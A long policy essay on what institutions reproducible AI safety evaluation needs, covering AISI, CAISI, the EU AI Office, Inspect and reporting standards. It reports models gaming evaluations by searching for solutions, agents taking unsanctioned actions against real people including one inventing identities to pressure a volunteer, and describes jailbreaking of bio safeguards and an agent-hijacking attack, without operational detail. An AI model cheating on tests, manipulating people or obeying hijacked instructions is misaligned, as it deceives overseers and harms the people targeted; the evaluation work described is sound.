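# What institutions reproducible AI safety evaluation needs

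## What a safety evaluation consists of and who carries it out

An AI safety evaluation tests what harm an AI model could do or help someone do, or how well its safeguards work. Developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic run these tests on their own models, usually before release. Government institutes and independent research groups run them too. The risks tested include cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and behaviour that could put a model beyond its operators' control. Companies use the results to decide what precautions a model needs, and governments use them to judge how fast the risks are growing.

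Evaluators publish many of these tests, at least in part. Can anyone run a published test of dangerous abilities on any developer's model and trust the result, or does reuse depend on an institution with a lasting mandate, legal powers or a permanent staff of experts? The difficulties are easiest to see in a single test.

### The parts of an evaluation

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests the most advanced models, built The Last Ones, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. The network has about 20 machines, and the full attack takes 32 steps, from a first look around to control of everything. AISI estimated in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* that a human would need 20 hours. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran the test on Kimi K3, a model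 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and finished the attack in one attempt out of ten. The strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

Those numbers depend on many choices, starting with the tasks. The Last Ones contains a route that its builders planted, and nobody defends the network. AISI's newer range, Zero Energy, has no planted route, and its machines have automated protection (Help Net Security, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026). Because of these differences, a model's success on one range is weak evidence of how it would perform on the other.

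The harness is the software that gives a model its instructions and tools, carries out its commands and records what happens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness close to AISI's set-up for The Last Ones. It gives the model a command line and Python. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so when the running record passes 130,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the model summarises the earlier turns and the harness replaces them with the summary. Without some way to shorten the record, a long attack would end when the model reached its limit.

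Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability, and the simplest way to do this is to let it use more tokens. AISI allows 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, a cyber range. Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that first completed the range, was still improving at that limit. McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, found the same effect outside cybersecurity. On twelve hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved scores by an average of 11.7 percentage points, though the gain varied widely between models. Letting models resubmit answers also helped. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, it added 25.2 points when the harness showed models whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it did not.

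The grader turns the record into a score. On The Last Ones, the score is the number of steps completed. Evaluators often use another language model to grade free-text answers. Someone also has to decide whether a model succeeded fairly. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* found that every model examined had at times tried to break the rules of its task, for example by searching the internet for the solution. AISI staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing a result.

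That ruling can change the result greatly, as it did when METR (2026), a research non-profit, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a "time horizon", the length of software task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. The estimate was about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours) when cheating counted as failure, and over 270 hours when it counted as success. METR considered neither figure robust. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's running record of these estimates, notes that anything above 16 hours is unreliable with the current tasks.

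The access level is what the evaluator may use. Roughly in order of depth, the levels are:

- the public product, with the filters that ordinary users meet;
- the same model with its safeguards switched off;
- the model's raw written reasoning, which shows how it went about the task;
- the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), which allow further training and a look at its internals.

OpenAI gave METR access to the final GPT-5.6 Sol, to a version without safeguards, and to the raw reasoning. AISI had to leave GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 out of one analysis in its cheating study because it lacked full access to their reasoning. Evaluators mostly avoid this problem with open-weight models, which anyone can download. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) about three weeks later.

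Giving evaluators deep access is also dangerous. In July 2026, AISI was testing agents with internet access and with the developers' misuse filters turned off. In 10 of 122 runs, agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). One agent invented several identities to pressure a volunteer into accepting malicious code, but the volunteer refused. An evaluator with this kind of access needs to contain the agents and monitor them live, as well as test them.

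The last part of an evaluation is the threshold, the rule that turns a score into a conclusion. Under OpenAI's framework, one way for a model to count as "Critical" in cybersecurity is to devise and carry out novel attacks on "hardened targets" from a high-level goal alone. After preliminary tests of its Astra model, OpenAI could not rule that level out, and in September 2026 it placed GPT-6 Astra there, the Indian outlet Mathrubhumi (2026) reported. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, reported no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. In December AISI announced that GPT-6 Astra had solved Zero Energy in every completed run. AISI calls that network hardened, though it had one important Windows protection switched off and no security team watching. Much of the apparent disagreement is about what "hardened" means, which none of the three scores can settle.

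### What evaluators publish and what they keep

Published reports usually outline the task and give the token budget, the number of attempts, the average scores and some caveats. Better reports include more detail. For example, the joint report on OpenAI's o1 by US AISI (2024), now CAISI, and UK AISI has sections on the design of the agent, the cost of the runs, statistical uncertainty and the review of transcripts. UK AISI also releases its harness software, Inspect, for free, along with dozens of ready-made tests and a procedure for elicitation experiments.

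Evaluators tend to withhold their hardest test environments, the solutions to them, and information that developers share in confidence. Developers keep model versions without safeguards from the public. There are decent reasons for some of this secrecy. A test that leaks into training data becomes a less reliable measure of ability. Paskov, Berglund and colleagues (2024) raise this problem for benchmarks in particular in *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce*. Publishing a solution could also waste the work of building a test. The Zero Energy test took five months to design, build and secure, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

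Outsiders can't always check the results of a safety test, even when the test is fully public. ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University, tests whether models can write working attacks for 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Anyone with enough computing power can run it on GLM-5.2 and check the score of 24% that AISI and CAISI report. Outsiders can't check the scores of the closed US models in the same way, because the two institutes ran those models with safeguards disabled. On the public versions, a low score might only mean that the model had refused to help.

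### Reproducible, portable and cumulative

A result that others can reuse needs up to three properties:

- A test is reproducible if another team with the record and the same access would get the same result within a stated error.
- It is portable if it measures the same thing on models from different developers.
- It is cumulative if people can compare later results with earlier ones and build on them.

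Paskov and colleagues define reproducibility in much the same way, but they use "portability" to mean that different institutions can run the test on their own equipment.

The first definition needs its "stated error" because results can vary by chance. If Kimi K3's true success rate on The Last Ones were exactly one in ten, a second team making ten attempts would see no successes about 35% of the time (0.9 to the tenth power). One team could therefore report "solved" and another "not solved" even though both had faithfully run the same test.

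Zero Energy looks reproducible so far, but it is not yet portable or cumulative. GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, so a second team with a copy of the network would probably get the same results. But all three are OpenAI models, and AISI has not yet tested other companies' models on the range. A faulty router also let the models pose as machines inside the network. If AISI repairs the fault, later scores will come from a somewhat different test.

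OpenAI's assessment of Astra combined automated benchmarks with expert judgement. Expert judgement can be portable without being reproducible. A panel of specialists could question every developer's model on the same terms in the same week, but a different panel might reach a different verdict, and next year's panel would have different members and standards.

To build a series of results that can be compared over time, someone has to keep the test the same. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task on its shorter cyber exercises purely for this reason, and accepts that the limit understates what models can do (*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*). For comparisons with older models, it uses 70 of its 96 tasks. It is less certain that a test carries over well to other developers' models. AISI notes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on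 Cyber?* that it did no specific elicitation for open-weight models and so probably underestimates them slightly. The problem would be clearer if a developer reran one in-house test on each of its own models, with undocumented tools built around them. The series would be useful to the company, but nobody else could repeat it or extend it to a rival's models.

### Mandate, powers and staff

Proposals for fixing these gaps usually call for a stronger institution, and "stronger" can mean at least three things.

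Standing authority is a lasting public mandate to evaluate that does not have to be renewed for each project. AISI has had one since 2023. Its founding document, the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute "is not a regulator" and is not responsible for decisions to release a model. CAISI has a comparable place in the US government, within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology.

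Among the bodies discussed here, only the EU's AI Office has legal powers, meaning the right to compel access, information or action, backed by penalties. According to Paskov and colleagues' 2024 summary of the EU's AI Act, the office can demand information from a developer, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, ask for safety measures, take a model off the market and impose fines.

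Continuous expert staffing means the same skilled people, or at least the same team, stay on from one model to the next. They keep the ranges running, read the transcripts and notice the faulty router. Time pressure makes it hard to improvise such a team. An AISI speaker said in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that the institute committed early to automated tests partly because it often has only a short time with a model before release. Governments also have to compete for staff with AI companies that have far more money, as *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, points out.

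| Body | Standing authority | Legal powers | Continuous expert staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developers' own teams | No public mandate | None, but full control of their own models | Yes |
| AISI (UK) | Yes, by government policy | None; voluntary agreements | Yes |
| CAISI (US) | Yes, within the Commerce Department | None to compel testing; agreements and open-weight releases | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Yes, by law | Yes | A safety unit, plus outside experts it can appoint |
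| Independent evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research | No public mandate | None; access by agreement | Yes, while funding lasts |

A regulator with the power to fine developers may still lack the technical skill to build a cyber range, and having that skill does not entitle an evaluator to access a developer's model. METR, for example, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol using deep access that OpenAI granted under a confidentiality agreement, and it warned readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

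People who work on the problem give four broad answers:

- Published protocols are enough, because any competent team can run an open test and check another team's work.
- An expert public institute can do the job without legal powers, because developers will cooperate with evaluators whose skill and discretion they trust.
- The law has to compel access and disclosure, because a developer can stop cooperating when the results become unwelcome.
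- Governments should license private auditors, known as independent verification organisations, to check AI systems against publicly set criteria.

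## The case that published protocols are enough

Safety tests are mostly software, which is easy to copy. Once a team has published its tasks, code and scoring rules, anyone with access to a model can rerun the test and look for mistakes the builders missed, without needing a government's permission. If a new administration closes an institute or changes its mission, other teams can still use the code they have already downloaded.

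To rerun a test, outsiders need its code, software that runs it the same way on their machines, and a report that states the settings. AISI's Inspect is software of this kind, and several groups have drafted rules for the reports.

### How Inspect lets one team rerun another's test

UK AISI released Inspect in May 2024 and now develops it with Meridian Labs. According to the *Inspect* documentation, every test has three parts. The dataset holds the questions and target answers. The solver gets an answer from the model, either with a single request or by running the model as an agent that uses tools over many turns. The scorer grades the result. Because the parts are separate, an evaluator can run the same questions and scorer on another company's model by changing one setting. Inspect supports more than 20 model providers, as well as open-weight models that evaluators host themselves.

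UK AISI's reference page *inspect_ai.log* shows that the log of each Inspect run records the exact version of the test's code, whether that code included changes not committed to the shared record, the versions of the supporting software, the model and its settings, the limits on tokens and time, and the grader. A second team can copy these settings and compare the two runs question by question. AISI's *Log Files* page shows that when someone corrects a score, Inspect keeps the old score beside the new one, with the editor's name and reason. If evaluators overrule the grader because a model cheated, anyone with the log can see each ruling and disagree with it.

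Tests change over time, so reruns need version numbers. Inspect Evals, a companion library of more than 200 ready-made tests, gives each test a number that goes up whenever a change makes new scores incomparable with old ones. *Running a Specific Version of an Evaluation Task*, from the library's documentation, gives the example of MLE-bench, a test made up of machine-learning competitions. In February 2026 the maintainers gave models more time per competition. GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model, won medals in 18% of the competitions under the earlier version and 32% under the later one. The 14-point difference has a standard error of about 13 points if the two runs are independent, so it may be chance. But someone who compared one model's old score with another model's new score could easily conclude that the second model was more capable when it had only been given more time.

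AISI also changes Inspect itself. In a release on October 28, 2026, it changed which user account Inspect uses to read files inside a test's container. Changes like this can break an older test, so a careful rerun also uses the version of Inspect that the original run used.

At the launch, the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said he hoped Inspect would be a "building block" for other institutes and researchers, according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute launches evaluations platform* (2024). By the release of Inspect Evals that November, more than 50 people had contributed to Inspect, some from AI companies and other safety institutes, AISI reported. The number now exceeds 240. UK AISI's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* adds that Apollo Research dropped its own framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and that METR built its evaluation platform on it. The US government's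 CAISI needed only the public code for its version of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. It took that version from the copy in Inspect Evals, according to an AISI engineer quoted in 2025 by Arcadia Impact, which then maintained the library.

Reruns also expose poor reporting. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) explains that the Inspect Evals team checks a new entry by running a leading model on part of the test and seeing whether the score comes within 5% of the published result. Larger gaps are fairly common, because authors leave out settings such as the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are. To save money, contributors often run only 10–20% of the questions or stop at $100, so they can miss rare faults.

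Demanding tests are expensive to run, even though copying them costs little. AISI notes in its playbook that, besides the test itself, evaluators need a safe place to run untrusted code, a way to audit their calls to model providers, and enough computing power to host large models. AISI has published its designs for much of this, which saves other teams work, but they still have to pay for their computers.

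### What the STREAM standard asks for

If missing settings are the usual obstacle, the obvious remedy is a checklist. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose one for benchmarks that measure whether a model could help with chemical or biological weapons. They drew up STREAM with advice from 23 experts in government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

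- **Threat relevance:** which kind of misuse the test bears on, what score would rule the danger in or out, and an example question.
- **Construction and scoring:** how many questions there are, how the graders work and how well they agree.
- **Elicitation:** the exact model version, the safeguards in force, and the prompts and tools.
- **Performance:** average scores, uncertainty and the number of runs.
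- **Baseline:** how human experts did, or some other point of comparison.
- **Interpretation:** the overall conclusion, the evidence that would have changed it, and how long staff had to consider the results before release.

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the checklist to three reports from that spring, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Usually two of the researchers scored each test separately, then all three settled the disagreements and invited the companies to object. The comparison counts 23 criteria because some of the 28 are alternatives (for example, a test may have human or automated graders). Eight of the 23 were fully met by at least one report, and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven.

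Individual reports did much worse than this combined best. OpenAI's met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, at least partly, for one test and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's best result was 11 of 23, and Google's was 5 of 19. All three companies had used versions of the same virology test. Only Google gave labelled confidence intervals for it, but it left out the scores of human experts, which the other two included. Each company could have filled some of its gaps by copying a rival's reporting. None of the three gave an example question, a full account of elicitation, or the results that would have changed its conclusion about risk.

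The virology test also shows that outsiders can check a well-documented result. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. It also disclosed that the models had only to pick a single correct answer. SecureBio, the non-profit that wrote the test, recommends a harder format in which a model has to find every correct answer. When SecureBio ran both models that way, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format had probably hidden an improvement in a dangerous skill.

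Reed and colleagues did something similar for Gemini 2.5 Pro without running any tests. They added human experts' scores from published papers to Google's chart. The model beat the experts on three of six tests and may have matched them on the others, although the experts had faced the harder format on the virology test. Google's own report showed only that the new model was somewhat better than older Gemini models.

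Both examples are good evidence for openness, because outsiders needed no legal power to correct the impression that a company's figures gave. The survey is small and old. It covers three reports from before STREAM existed, chosen because they were unusually detailed. Its authors, who had all helped write the standard, thought reporting was improving over time. Some private evaluators now follow common rules as well. SecureBio, which assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, applies the AEF-1 standard, which it developed with other members of the AI Evaluator Forum.

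### A conference rule for safety claims

A developer can ignore STREAM without penalty. In May 2026, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues proposed a penalty in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. Under their proposal, NeurIPS, one of the leading machine-learning conferences, would stop accepting strong safety claims that no independent expert can check.

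Vishwarupe and colleagues argue that the field's disclosure norms are backwards. In most of machine learning, researchers disclose more when a claim matters more, but they often disclose less when the claim is that a powerful model is safe. Their main example is Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment for it, and AISI and a centre at the Alan Turing Institute published their own assessments. But Anthropic redacted key sections, and outsiders still can't reproduce the results that bear on safety. They also cite evidence that attack success rates, a common measure of how well safeguards hold, often can't be compared between systems.

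The rule would cover claims that a highly capable model is safe enough, below a danger threshold or adequately protected. It would cover a benchmark score only if the authors used the score to argue for such a conclusion. For each claim, the authors would fill in a "claim inventory" entry with the evidence needed to check the claim, the level of disclosure they want and the main uncertainties. The entry would also limit the claim's scope to the model version, environment, safeguards and tools they tested. The level of disclosure would limit what they may conclude.

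| Disclosure tier | When it applies | What the authors provide | What the claim can support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Publication adds no material risk | Prompts, code, scoring rules, model version and instructions for a rerun | An ordinary empirical conclusion |
| Controlled | Publication would be risky, but experts can review the material in confidence | Everything to a panel or approved auditor, and a summary to the public | A strong conclusion with stated qualifications |
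| Restricted | Even confidential review isn't feasible | The claim and the reasons for secrecy | Background only, never a conclusion that a model is below a threshold or fit for release |

Vishwarupe and colleagues call the last rule "right-scaling". Authors who can't show their evidence to anyone may still describe what they did, but they must weaken their conclusion to fit what readers can check.

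They illustrate the tiers with an invented paper. Its authors claim, based on 2,400 internal prompts, that a model called Frontier-7B stays below a threshold for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The prompts aren't safe to publish, so the claim can't go in the public tier, where anyone with access to the model could test it. The authors instead ask for controlled disclosure, in which a panel receives the prompts, the grading instructions, the score for each prompt, the reasoning behind the threshold and access to the exact model.

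In the example, the panel accepts the claim with three caveats. The authors hadn't tested the model as an agent, and they hadn't checked whether it behaved differently because it recognised a test. Also, the grading model's grades differed from those of the majority of human graders on about 8% of a sample of 200. At that rate, they would differ on about 190 of the 2,400 prompts, which might be enough to move the result across a nearby threshold. Readers would probably never have learned this without the panel. If the authors had refused confidential review, they could have mentioned the test in the paper but not concluded that Frontier-7B was below the threshold.

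NeurIPS would start with five questions on its existing checklist for authors. In the second year, it would try out the panel on at most five papers per cycle. In the third, it would introduce public labels and penalties, which range from a request for revisions to rejection.

### When a test is too dangerous to publish

A good test of whether a model could help build a biological weapon contains questions that a weapon-builder would want answered. Publishing those questions with their answers could cause the harm the test is meant to prevent, and publishing working attacks on real software carries the same risk.

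Supporters of openness can partly reply that much of a test's method is harmless to publish. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has drafted reporting tiers for biological safety tests, and its *Issue Brief* recommends that reports give the primary methods, the models tested and the expertise of any human participants. Reed and colleagues suggest publishing a single example question with the pathogen's name removed, as OpenAI did in 2024. These details help readers judge a test but are not enough to rerun it.

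Vishwarupe and colleagues rely on their panel to fill this gap. Its five to seven members would serve three-year terms and would not review papers by recent collaborators. NeurIPS has no secure computers or legal agreements for handling such material, so national safety institutes such as AISI, independent evaluators such as METR, and trusted university laboratories would host the reviews. Each paper would take the panel an estimated 40 to 60 hours.

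This is a standing institution, though its supporters would rather call it peer review. It needs expert staff who stay on from year to year and a lasting mandate, which could come from a conference instead of a government. It doesn't need legal powers, because authors hand over their material in return for publication. Vishwarupe and colleagues want to spread the work across many hosts so that no single government's budget or change of administration can stop it. That makes the system sturdier, but many of the hosts they name are government institutes. They admit that with only one host left, the system would be centralised again.

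Their own examples show how much depends on the hosts. They cite live tests of whether a model helps with biological and similar weapons as a case where even confidential review isn't feasible. Elsewhere, they would send claims about such weapons to a safety institute with expertise in chemistry and biology. A company could therefore defend a strong claim about biological weapons only if a suitable institute existed and had time to review it. STREAM creates a similar dependence. When a developer withheld details for security reasons, Reed and colleagues counted those details as reported if a third party had vouched for them.

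The rule would also apply only to people who want to publish at NeurIPS. Anthropic, for example, made its case for Mythos Preview in its own documents. Vishwarupe and colleagues answer that companies value the prestige of peer review, and that readers could learn something about a claim from a refusal to accept even confidential scrutiny. The second point is fair. The first seems weak for the most important claims, because companies already release models based on reports that no conference has reviewed.

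### Whether standards can do harm on their own

Paskov and colleagues support standards for evaluating general-purpose AI, but they argue that written standards are not enough on their own and could even do harm. Because the methods and the risks are both changing quickly, a rigid standard can hold evaluators to an outdated method and discourage better ones. They also argue that any programme of standards, including their own, could backfire in two ways. Extra procedures could put off new evaluators while skilled people are scarce, and people could take the existence of a standard to mean that the risks are under control.

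The worry about false security applies to STREAM because a developer could meet its criteria for describing elicitation by reporting a weak attempt in full detail. Shared software has a related weakness. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge that an error in an Inspect Evals test affects everyone who uses the library.

Paskov and colleagues propose a permanent EU taskforce to keep the standards up to date. Its members would be vetted independent researchers, and it would sit within either the scientific panel or the advisory forum, two bodies that the EU's AI Act created. The taskforce would revise the standards about once a year, approve outside evaluators, and audit both the evaluators' tests and the developers' own. It would depend on developers for documents and access to models, which Paskov and colleagues hoped to secure through commitments in the EU's code of practice. They picked the EU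 because in 2024 it was the only jurisdiction with a law that required such evaluations. Their case rests partly on the assumption, which they state but don't test, that standards have more influence when they come from institutions that can enforce them. They also warn that the taskforce could struggle to recruit and could become too slow to keep up.

Defenders of openness can reply that standards don't need a regulator to stay current. McCaslin and colleagues published STREAM as a first version and invited others to revise it. The Inspect Evals team changes its tests in public and numbers each change. Paskov and colleagues themselves list community-led standards among the possible complements or substitutes for their taskforce.

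But somebody still has to do the revising, and the record of Inspect Evals suggests that volunteers can't do it all. AISI had paid for the library's upkeep from the beginning. In autumn 2025 Arcadia Impact asked AISI to fund the equivalent of three full-time posts and got 1.2. Staff at AISI and CAISI were reporting that some tests crashed and that others failed without anyone noticing. The library survived the cut in government support only because private donors then gave the $50,000 that Arcadia had requested to cover the gap.

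A London non-profit now maintains Inspect Evals, according to Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0*. Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* says the team no longer accepts code for new tests and instead asks authors to list their work in a register. Authors can still publish a test this way without anyone's permission. But Inspect Evals' *About the Register* describes the quality checks on entries as "fairly minimal", so a team that picks a test from the register has to do much of the checking itself.

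## The case for an expert public institute without legal powers

Somebody has to check tests before others rely on them, and somebody has to keep the most dangerous tests, which can't go into a public register. A permanent team of government specialists could do both. Supporters also argue that such a team would get better evidence if it had no power to punish anyone, because they expect developers to show a partner their unfinished safeguards but to show a regulator only what the law requires.

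The UK's AISI is the main example of such an institute. In 2025 it spent several months attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI later described the work in enough detail for readers to follow it from beginning to end.

### One AISI test from agreement to publication

AISI chooses which risks to test for before it has a particular model to evaluate. Its October 2024 paper, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, lists four areas: misuse (chemical, biological and cyber), effects on people and society, autonomous systems, and the strength of safeguards. AISI favours risks that could do the most harm, that governments know most about and that others aren't already covering. Biological misuse easily meets the first two criteria.

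AISI also prepares as much of its testing as it can in advance. Before staff connect to a model, they write and approve the experiments, the scoring, the rules for elicitation and a draft report, including the kind of headline claims they expect to make. AISI compares this to preregistration, the scientific practice of fixing an analysis before seeing the data. Staff leave the final prompts and settings open because these depend on the model. This preparation is mainly meant to save time and catch mistakes when a release is close, but it should also make it harder to pick a convenient interpretation afterwards.

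OpenAI had voluntary agreements with both AISI and CAISI. The biological work began in May 2025 and continued through two releases: ChatGPT Agent, which operates a computer on the user's behalf, in July, and GPT-5 in August. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), AISI received:

- prototypes of safeguards that OpenAI had not released;
- "helpful-only" versions of the models, with some of their guardrails removed;
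- OpenAI's internal guidance on what counts as biological misuse;
- the written reasoning of the models that monitor conversations for misuse;
- the option of having some protections switched off, so that it could attack the others separately.

OpenAI also disabled the system that bans suspicious accounts. AISI's successes show the developer where its defences are weak, but they don't measure how easily an outsider could break in, because real attackers would have none of these advantages.

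AISI, in turn, doesn't reveal its full methods to developers, and it wants them to guarantee that they won't log its test questions. Inside the institute, staff use code names for each company and each pre-release test, and only people on a named list see the details.

The AISI team combined specialists in attacking AI systems with experts in biosecurity. They searched by hand and with automated tools for universal jailbreaks, which are general methods of getting round a model's safety rules. AISI and OpenAI met about once a week. AISI attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and AISI attacked again. When a result raised a new question, OpenAI sometimes built a special configuration so that AISI could investigate.

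AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led to engineering changes, others to changes in policy enforcement or further training of the classifiers that flag dangerous content. One group of faults let harmful material enter or leave the product without triggering moderation. OpenAI also kept the universal jailbreaks AISI had found against its monitors and used them to measure later versions.

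By the end, AISI judged the full system substantially stronger. Finding a universal attack now took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings, so OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before the attack was ready.

CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, published a stronger version of this story, in which the dozen or more flaws would have let users develop biological weapons and OpenAI fixed all of them before releasing GPT-5. OpenAI described several kinds of fix but did not say that it had fixed every flaw or that every fix came before the release. It also noted that some of the failures would have been much harder to find without AISI's special access.

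The public learned about the work in September 2025, when OpenAI and Anthropic both described their collaborations with the two institutes. AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is a short post that refers readers to the companies' own accounts. OpenAI did not list the vulnerabilities or report how often AISI's attacks succeeded before and after the fixes. Nobody outside could repeat the test, and even AISI would struggle to, because the prototypes changed from week to week. The work is decent evidence that the safeguards improved, but it gives other evaluators little they could run on another company's model.

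AISI's tests of what models can do follow a more regular pattern. In 2024 it was piloting three tiers of tests, where worrying results in one tier led to testing in the next.

| Tier | When AISI uses it | Main methods | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | To find possible concerns quickly | Automated questions and agent tasks | A few days to run, 1–2 weeks with checks and reporting |
| 2 | When tier 1 suggests a relevant rise in dangerous ability | Elicitation tailored to the model, new attacks, some testing by experts | 1–2 weeks |
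| 3 | After a large jump in ability or a worrying tier 2 result | Extensive expert testing, sometimes trials of how much a model helps people | Several weeks |

The automated tests are the easiest to repeat, but AISI warns against drawing strong conclusions from them alone. Expert testing gives a deeper view of a model but is harder to reproduce, because the experts usually try each scenario only once.

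### What AISI has found

By December 2025 AISI had evaluated more than 30 models in about two years, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025). It had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. The time its staff needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Protection still varied between companies.

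Several hours is not long for a determined attacker. In May 2026, *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report published in The Indian Express, described how AISI's team got hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. It also described how the team got step-by-step instructions for making anthrax from a chatbot that The New York Times agreed not to name. After that chatbot refused, the testers used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it answered.

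The rise from minutes to hours fits the claim that AISI helps developers improve, but OpenAI also mentions more than 5,000 hours of other testing of its biological safeguards across three campaigns. Without a similar model that AISI never tested to compare with, it's hard to say how much of the improvement came from the institute.

Cooperation seems to have deepened over time. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a relationship that began with consultations and grew into access at several stages of a model's development. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 without releasing it publicly, AISI was the only government body outside the US with access for safety testing. AISI published its findings six days after the announcement.

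### CAISI's agreements with developers

CAISI also works by agreement with developers. Its partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic date from 2024, and both companies have since renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's AI policy. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the total to five developers.

By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on advanced models that were still unreleased, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* from NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. This doesn't mean CAISI had done more than AISI, because NIST counts evaluations, including those done after release, while AISI's figure of 30 is a count of models and is five months older.

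Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings. Evaluators from other parts of government can take part, and they give regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of national security experts from several agencies. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* explains that CAISI's job is to lead the unclassified evaluations and to coordinate with the defence, energy and intelligence agencies. CAISI received the new name in that title in autumn 2026.

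The clearest public example of CAISI's skill is also from 2025. Early access to ChatGPT Agent helped its staff learn how the system worked, and they later attacked the released product. They found two ordinary software flaws that at first seemed useless because OpenAI's other protections blocked any attack that used them. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

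The combined attack worked about half the time. Under certain circumstances, an attacker could have taken over the computer systems the agent was using in that session and impersonated the user on websites where the user had logged in. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day of hearing about it. A fixed benchmark would probably have missed this attack, since finding it took people who knew both conventional hacking and the weaknesses of language models, and who kept going after their first idea failed. That is a good argument for permanent expert staff, but not for or against giving them legal powers.

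### Why keep the evaluator and the regulator apart?

In September 2024 the UK government was planning a bill that would make developers' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, which operates at some distance from ministers. *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* (2024), a Tony Blair Institute paper with co-authors from several universities, supports a legal basis for AISI but opposes making it a regulator. It argues that AISI's influence comes from its technical reputation, and compares it to NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory, neither of which is a regulator. Companies cooperate with AISI because they trust it, and the paper argues that enforcement powers would undermine that trust.

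Their model for the split comes from health data. The National Data Guardian is legally independent of the health department and issues guidance, but the Information Commissioner's Office has the power to enforce data law. They believe the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation was less effective because the government never made it independent, as it had intended to. AISI's mandate still comes from government policy, and Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* noted that CAISI had no permanent basis in law when it announced its new agreements.

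The Tony Blair Institute paper supports regulation, including binding risk management and reporting duties for large developers, and accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for the most advanced AI. Under its proposal, AISI would write the standards, run tests when they advanced the science, and share relevant information with existing regulators. Private assessors, rather than AISI, could carry out many of the evaluations that the law required.

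The paper's contributors included staff of companies that the new regulator might oversee. The Oxford Internet Institute named Anthropic, Microsoft, Meta and the data company Scale AI, and added that not every co-author agreed with every point. Developers have an interest in an evaluator that can't fine them. That doesn't make the argument wrong, but it's a reason to look for evidence beyond the companies' preferences.

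The OpenAI case provides some evidence that companies share more with an institute that has no legal powers. A regulator could have demanded documents and access to a model. It would have had more trouble demanding weekly conversations with engineers, or configurations built to answer a question nobody had thought of a week earlier, and much of what helped AISI was of this kind. But AISI's experience shows only that companies will share a great deal with a partner. It can't show that they would share less with an enforcer, because no enforcer ran the same test. A company that expects demands from a regulator might even share more with the institute, which would be a reason to have both.

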